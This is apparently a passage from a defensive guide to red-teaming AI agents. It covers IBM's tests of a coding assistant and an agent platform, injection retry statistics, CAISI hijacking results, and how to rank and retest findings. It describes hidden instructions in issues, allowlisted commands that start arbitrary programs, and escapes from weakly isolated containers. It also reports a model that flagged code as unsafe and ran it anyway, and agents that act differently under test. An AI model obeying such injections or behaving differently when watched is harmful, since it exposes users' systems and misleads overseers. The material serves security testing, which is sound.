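The testers found that a contributor could influence the fixes the assistant proposed. When an issue described an error that didn't match the code, the assistant often accepted the issue's description and could be led to change its working copy to match. This didn't change the original project directly, but the assistant could then propose a harmful change to a reviewer. The reviewer might not notice, because an issue could contain instructions that the assistant read but a person did not see.

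The assistant also had a tool that could run only the commands on a permitted list. The developers had compiled the list from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous. But some of the permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs, so either kind of attacker could run any program on the product's servers.

What happened next depended on isolation, and there was very little. From inside the container, the testers could connect out to a server of their own. The container could also reach internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of the projects registered with the assistant. Someone with no more than the right to post an issue on one project could therefore have got at the code of others. (The paper does not specify whether the copies in this test environment were customers' real code.)

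The assistant also helped attackers by posting detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own project until something worked. Withholding this feedback conflicts a little with OpenAI's advice that operators should know which control blocked a task, but the company running the assistant can record the reason in its own log and give outsiders only a short refusal.

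### IBM's test of a platform for building agents

The second product was a feature of a larger AI service. Users could assemble a chatbot agent from ready-made tools, try it out, and publish it at a randomly generated public address.

The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user with legitimate access to the design page. They tested whether such a user could get from an agent into parts of the service that no agent should reach. They ruled building a malicious agent out of scope, since anyone could do that on such a platform. The paper mentions no access to source code for this test.

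Two tools made this possible. One ran Python programs, and the other let users write new tools in Python. Neither restricted what the programs could do, because the developers regarded the platform as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

The testers asked the agent for a program that would give them remote control of the container. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also have gained control without the model, because the tool builder had a debugging page that ran any custom tool with any input. This page would have worked even if the model had refused every request, and a tester who had only chatted with the agent would have missed it.

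The testers found that the container had no limits on outbound connections, hardly any filtering of system calls, and access to sensitive resources on the host machine. It also held security certificates, the addresses of internal services, and files from earlier sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

The IBM team reported both sets of findings to the people responsible for the products and gave them technical details to help with repairs.

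### Three assumptions the developers had made

Afterwards the researchers asked the development teams what protections they had relied on. They describe three.

The GitHub assistant's developers had treated tagging an issue as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the user had agreed only to have a bug investigated, and couldn't have known what else the issue would lead the agent to do. An approval gate would have shown the user each consequential action before it happened.

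They also relied on lists of permitted and forbidden commands. The software matched text exactly, and it skipped the forbidden list if a command matched the permitted one. As with Aegis's database rule, a command's text did not reliably show what the command would do.

The last assumption was that the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had hosted other applications without trouble. Those applications did a fixed set of things, while an agent runs programs that are written after it is deployed. The monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, so it raised no alarm about the agent, whose activity came from a trusted internal service. The logs also didn't always record the agents' steps.

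With each assumption, the team relied on something it had not tested with an agent in it. A simple test of any one of them would probably have exposed the problem. For example, trying once to contact an outside server from inside each container would have shown that outbound traffic was open. Blocking that traffic would have stopped the remote connections even if the other flaws remained.

Two tests can't show how common such flaws are. The products came from one team's workload, the team chose which tests to publish, and clean results would have made a much less interesting paper. The tests do show that strict development processes don't reliably prevent these flaws. Both tests are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the current state of the products.

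### How many attempts are enough

An email that fails to manipulate the agent once may still work the next time, because a model's output varies, so the tester repeats the attempt. Suppose the email fails all 60 times.

Let *p* be the true chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

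(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

As with the sample of 60 payments, the tester can rule out a rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not a lower rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate limit.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 5% success rate would not reassure the company, because an attacker could send 20 emails for free and have a 64% chance of at least one success.

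The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose the company requires clerks to catch at least 90% of planted errors. A clerk who catches all of the first 20 could still have a true catch rate of 86%. The clerk would have to catch 29 in a row before the tester could be 95% confident that the rate was above 90%.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If one attempt in 60 gets through, the tester has proved that the control can fail and needs no statistics to report it.

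Sending the same email sixty times measures how often that email works, but reveals little about how often others would. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from CAISI, a centre within NIST, provides evidence of this. CAISI staff tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, and succeeded 57% of the time on average. When they made 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. With an independent 57% chance on each attempt, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. So some attacks must have kept failing when repeated, while others needed only a few tries. After a couple of dozen failures, a tester will probably learn more from a new email than from sending the old one again.

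A real attacker studies what failed and tries something else. In the same report, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. The team wrote the attacks using one set of tasks and measured them on another, so they had not simply fitted them to the test. The model and the percentages are long out of date, but the size of the jump is a good reason to distrust any score that comes only from known attacks.

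CAISI's more recent *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people in a public competition made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The average was about 19,000 attempts per model, so 60 attempts is very few by comparison. Some models may have failed only rarely, and the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

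In the competition, attacks that worked against the more resistant models were also particularly likely to work against the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A tester with little time can therefore start with attacks that have worked against a more resistant model. A company that moves its agent to a cheaper model should expect some old attacks to start working again.

Repetition matters much less when ordinary code makes the decision. If the payment system compares the amount with €10,000 and refuses anything larger, the same request gets the same answer every time, so the tester needs to send it only once. The tester does need to cover every route and every awkward case. The company might have four ways to submit a payment: the agent's tool, the website, a file upload and the nightly job. On each, the tester could try exactly €10,000, one cent more, a larger sum in another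 currency, a negative amount, and an amount with a comma where the system expects a point. These 20 tests would establish more about the limit than sending 3,000 emails to the model.

When a test depends on timing, the tester should repeat it many times and under a heavy load. For example, two payments that arrive together may pass or fail depending on which one the system handles first. Results can also change if somebody edits the settings, so the tester should record the version and settings with each result.

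### What a test can miss

A test covers only the routes somebody thought of. If the nightly job isn't on the tester's list, all the tests of the other three routes can pass while the job makes unrestricted payments. The best remedy is to build the list from the credentials that can move money rather than from the architecture diagram. A second tester who hasn't seen the first one's plan also helps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately break parts of the system to see how the rest behaves.

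The copy may also differ from the live system. If engineers built it from the settings stored with the code, it would have the correct limit of €2,000, and the test would pass while the live system still allowed €20,000. Loading the live settings into the copy avoids this. The owner might also permit one or two harmless checks in production, such as requesting a payment of €2,001 between two of the company's own accounts and confirming that the system holds it.

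**Models that behave differently under test.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A dummy supplier called "Test Supplier 1", with a round-numbered invoice, is an obvious clue that the agent is being tested. A model might be more careful because the situation resembles a safety test, or less careful because it has been told that nothing is real, as Anthropic's models had been.

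Realistic names, amounts and working hours reduce the clues, but testers can't be sure they have removed them all. The agencies also recommend varying the conditions, including when the test runs and whether other agents are present. If the agent refuses suspicious emails at 10 a.m. in a quiet copy but accepts some in the middle of a busy day, the first result was weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. The company can also compare the test with the live records, for instance by checking whether the agent asks for approval about as often in both.

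Direct calls avoid the problem because they don't involve the model. A database rejects a forbidden change whether or not anyone is testing it. This is perhaps the best argument for putting the important limits in ordinary code, where a tester can verify them.

The agencies say that reliably validating an agent's behaviour is "nearly impossible" because existing methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and capture real conditions only partly. Researchers at Princeton University reached a milder version of this view after more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. They call their results preliminary, but consistent with growing reports of a gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in real use. The tests are still worth running because one successful attack is informative however poor the method is, but a clean result does not justify removing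 a safeguard such as a payment limit.

A red-team result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. A new model, a rewritten prompt, an extra tool or a changed setting can make the result obsolete. OpenAI recommends a fresh review after such changes, and that review should include new tests. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider may update the model without any action by the company, so the company should either keep the model on a fixed version or repeat the tests on a schedule.

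Repeating every test by hand would be too expensive, but most of them don't need a person. The 20 tests of the payment limit can run automatically after every change and take perhaps a minute. Sixty emails at three minutes each take three hours of machine time, which is reasonable when the model, the prompt or the tools change. According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP manual similarly recommends turning each successful attack into a permanent automated test and a new monitoring rule.

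An automated collection of old attacks gradually becomes the kind of fixed test that CAISI's team easily beat, so the company still needs people to invent new attacks, perhaps once a year and before any large increase in what the agent is allowed to do. If the budget covers only a few days of this work, they should focus on the agent's irreversible actions.

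## Reporting, ranking and retesting the gaps

Suppose the tester's email changes the dummy supplier's account number without a clerk's approval. Before the company can act, someone has to work out which rule this breaks, how much it could cost, who should fix it and how to check that the fix works.

### From an observation to a finding

Auditors have a standard format for this. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* lists the criteria (what is required), the condition (what exists), the effect, the cause and a recommendation. For a control gap, it helps to add the evidence, the kind of gap, an owner and the test that will close the finding. Here are four findings for the accounts-payable agent, one for each control:

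| | Bank details (approval) | Outbound connections (isolation) | Payment log (monitoring) | Payment token (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A clerk confirms each new account number by phone before it takes effect | Programs the agent writes have no network access | Each entry shows the account paid | The token can only submit payments |
| Observed fact | One email changed a dummy supplier's account number | A program sent a random phrase to the tester's server | None of 60 sampled entries shows the account | The token changed a dummy supplier's record |
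| Evidence | Copies of the record from before and after | The server's log | The entries, and the bank's statement | The supplier database's log |
| Kind of gap | Absent | Partial: the firewall rule covers only the harness | Ineffective: the log can't show where money went | Absent: nothing limits the token to payments |
| Cause | The agent's supplier credential can save changes | The firewall rule is older than the agent's ability to run programs | The log copies the request, which has only a supplier number | An engineer copied the permissions of a clerk's account |
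| Possible effect | Up to €4 million a day goes to a thief | An outsider gets every supplier's invoices | Nobody notices payments to the wrong account | The same theft, by another route |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Head of infrastructure | Payment system manager | Payment system manager |
| Repair | The agent proposes changes, and the database saves them only after approval | Block all traffic from these programs | Record the account and the bank's reply | Issue a narrower token and revoke the old one |
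| Closing test | Repeat the email, then try a direct call | Try again with several kinds of program | Check a new payment against every finance rule, using only the log | Try to edit a supplier with each token |

A real finding would also give each owner's name.

The observed fact and the possible effect belong in separate rows because the evidence for them differs. The tester saw one record change in a copy of the system, while the €4 million was calculated from the agent's limits. A manager who disputes the calculation may still accept that the record changed.

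The cause named in a report should show the owner what to fix. "The email manipulated the model" explains why the model made the call, but the database would have saved the same change if the model had made a mistake. Naming the credential's permission as the cause tells the owner what to change.

### Ranking the findings

| Finding | Maximum completed effect | Reversibility | What triggers it | Chance of noticing in time |
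|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details | €4 million a day | Poor, once the thief has moved the money | One convincing email | Low, because the credential is valid |
| Payment token | €4 million a day | Poor, for the same reason | Text that leads the agent to use the token outside its payment tool | Low, for the same reason |
| Outbound connections | Disclosure of every supplier's invoices | None | A malicious spreadsheet | Very low, because nobody watches this traffic |
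| Payment log | No direct loss | Fair, because the bank has the missing numbers | Any payment | Low, because nobody needs the field until something goes wrong |

The gaps are ranked by effect first, and the other columns break ties. The bank details rank above the token because they are easier to exploit. There is no formula for converting the harm from leaked prices into euros, so the head of accounts payable has to decide whether the disclosure is worse than the theft. Here, the head of accounts payable ranks the theft first.

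The company does not have to fix the gaps in ranked order. If the firewall rule takes ten minutes to write, the company should add it the same day, even though that finding ranks third.

**Multiplied scores.** Many companies instead rate each problem from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. Suppose an assessor scores the bank details gap 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 and the payment log gap 4 × 10 × 10 = 400. The two tie, although the bank details gap could cost €4 million in a day and the payment log gap loses nothing directly. If the assessor lowers the bank details gap's detection rating from 5 to 4, its score falls to 320 and the payment log gap ranks first.

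In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), the statistician Donald Wheeler explains that such ratings give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. In one of his car-manufacturing examples, a safety hazard and a flaw in the car's finish both score 360. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* reports that the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the multiplied score with a table of high, medium and low priorities.

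Wheeler recommends sorting by severity, then likelihood, then difficulty of detection. One reader objected that this would always rank work at 1,000 feet above work at 10 feet, even if the lower job caused 60 accidents a month. The objection is fair, and grouping severity into a few broad bands only partly resolves it.

OWASP has a scoring system for agents, AIVSS, that has a similar weakness. It starts with a standard severity score for a software flaw, then adds points for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy and memory. An assessor judges each feature absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). In one example, an attacker gradually steers an agent into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw scores 2.1 out of 10 and the features total 6.5. With a multiplier of 0.97 for how readily attackers could exploit the flaw, the result is:

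2.1 + (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 7.1

That is "High", although the example gives the agent no points for tools. If the assessor had judged just one of the full features partial, the score would have been 6.7, or "Medium". OWASP warns users not to average the scores or read much into the decimals. Its advice on cases like this one is more useful than the score. OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone will barely reduce the risk.

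FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), part of the rules for cloud services that US government agencies use, avoids the arithmetic by setting target deadlines with a lookup table. In one class of service, the provider has four days to mitigate a flaw with the worst potential impact if attackers could probably exploit it and reach it from the internet. The provider has eight days if attackers could probably exploit the flaw but couldn't reach it from the internet, and 32 days if they probably couldn't exploit it. These rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March.

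FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) defines a flaw as internet-reachable if data from the internet can trigger it, even when the affected system has no internet connection. This definition suits agents well. The supplier database would count, because a stranger's email can lead the agent to change it. Unless providers have evidence otherwise, they also have to assume that attackers can automate an attack.

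### How gaps combine

Separate rankings can hide a route that uses several gaps:

1. An attacker sends a malicious spreadsheet. The agent's program reads the folder of invoices and sends them to the attacker, because outbound connections are open.
2. The attacker picks the suppliers with the largest unpaid invoices and emails the agent new account numbers for them. The agent saves the numbers without approval.
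3. The payments go out. They match the suppliers' records, which now contain the thief's account numbers.
4. A monitor that looks for payments to new accounts raises no alarm, because the log doesn't show the account paid.

The payment log ranked last on its own, but in this attack it could determine whether the loss is an hour's payments or a month's. FedRAMP asks providers to consider how a new flaw interacts with earlier ones, including those they have already partly or fully mitigated.

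The assessor should report the whole route as an additional finding, ranked by the damage it leads to. Requiring approval for new account numbers would prevent the theft, but the attacker would still get the invoices. The attacker could also use the payment token to bypass the approval step if the company adds it only to the agent's supplier tool. All four findings therefore stay open until each has passed its own test.

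### Containment and compensating controls

The company should limit the damage before the full repair is finished. On the day of the test, it can remove the agent's permission to save bank details and have clerks make the three or so changes a day by hand. It can block the programs' network traffic and make the supplier database reject edits from the payment token. It can also start comparing the accounts on its bank statement with a list of account numbers clerks confirmed by phone.

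FedRAMP distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the risk from a flaw, from remediation, which removes the flaw. Its guidance on a recent government directive lets providers mitigate a flaw without removing it, until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. For the accounts-payable agent, a filter that removed emails about new bank details would be a weak mitigation, because an attacker could put the new account number in an invoice instead.

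A compensating control is a longer-term substitute for a required one. NIST's *compensating controls* requires "equivalent or comparable protection", which rules out many substitutes that companies propose. Suppose the database supplier needs three months to build the approval step, and the company proposes capping payments to recently changed accounts at €5,000 a day. A thief could still take €300,000 over 60 working days. Having clerks make all the changes, with the usual phone call, would give comparable protection. The company would still have to test that the agent can't make changes in the meantime.

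### Accepting a risk or withdrawing the agent

A company may decide to leave a gap open for a while, for example because the payment log might need a software update that is due in March. The person who accepts the risk should be responsible for the possible loss, and shouldn't be the engineer who would otherwise have to fix the gap. The written acceptance should give the reason, the largest loss the company is prepared to bear, any compensating control, and an expiry date such as 31 March 2027. It should also specify what happens if the gap is still open on that date, for example that the agent stops making payments. Otherwise people tend to renew the acceptance without thinking.

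FedRAMP requires a provider to label a flaw "accepted" and explain why if it hasn't fully mitigated or removed the flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or doesn't expect to. This prevents a finding from staying "in progress" for years. The required details don't include an expiry date, so a company that borrows the format should add one.

A company should withdraw an agent if the agent could cause a greater loss before anyone could stop it than its owner will accept, and no enforceable control would reduce that loss. It should also do so if the company can't tell whether the harm is already happening.

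Operators can withdraw an agent partially. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures. The accounts-payable agent could go back to preparing payments for people to release, although that would take up most of a clerk's day. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be less risky.

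### Which work to do first

OpenAI's checklist for heads of security starts with listing pilots and live agents and ranking them by potential impact. It then covers the conditions for giving an agent more reach, limits on its authority, realistic tests, a review after each change and, last, planning how to intervene.

The appendix to the Five Eyes guidance starts with design, which covers strong authentication, a sandbox, least privilege and short-lived credentials. Development comes next, with measures such as using only components the owner fully understands, managing suppliers' risks and modelling threats. Incident response is again last. The appendix contains no inventory of agents, presumably on the assumption that none are running yet.

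A company without agents can follow the appendix, but one that has just discovered a dozen should start with OpenAI's inventory and record each missing prerequisite as a finding. Neither source's order is mandatory, and in the second case I would move the ability to stop an agent from last place to second, because the company may need it while working on everything else.

### Retesting and closing a finding

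| What changed | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All tests that go through the model, including old attack emails | The new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored |
| Prompt | The same tests, plus a direct call for each rule whose wording changed | The old wording may have been the only control |
| Tool | Approval, sandbox and logging tests for each of its actions, alone and combined with other tools | A new action may have no gate |
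| Permission | Every forbidden action with the new credential, then revocation and a stop drill | The credential may permit more than the policy |
| Data source | Attack text placed in the new source, and a search for leaked marker data | Anyone who can write to the source can now influence the agent |

Tests of limits that ordinary code enforces are optional after a change of model, but they are quick enough to run anyway.

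Some retests should happen even if nobody has changed the agent. OWASP recommends reassessment when new attack methods appear and at scheduled reviews. FedRAMP treats an outdated description of a control as itself a flaw. If the company's documents still show the approval step in the database after engineers have moved it to the harness, the next tester may test the wrong component.

After an engineer reports a fix, the finding should stay open until someone else has repeated the test that exposed the gap, recorded the version and settings, and saved the target system's own log of the refusal. The tester should also check that an approved change goes through. For the bank details, the tester should try the payment token as well as the agent's normal tool, then confirm that the live system has the same settings as the copy.

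The company also has to find out whether anyone used the gap before the repair. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells federal agencies to check for this in certain cases in its June directive on security updates. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA encourages other organisations to adopt similar practices. If the agent has been able to save changes to bank details for six months, it may have made about 360. Confirming each one in a ten-minute call would take 60 hours, so staff should start with the suppliers who are owed the most.

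Repairing the payment log doesn't add the missing account numbers to old entries. The closed finding should therefore give the date from which the log is complete, and staff should check earlier payments against the bank's statements.

The final entry should record whether the company repaired the gap, accepted the risk, withdrew the agent or found that the original observation was wrong. If a later test fails, the assessor should reopen the same finding instead of creating a new one, so the owner can see that the first repair didn't last.
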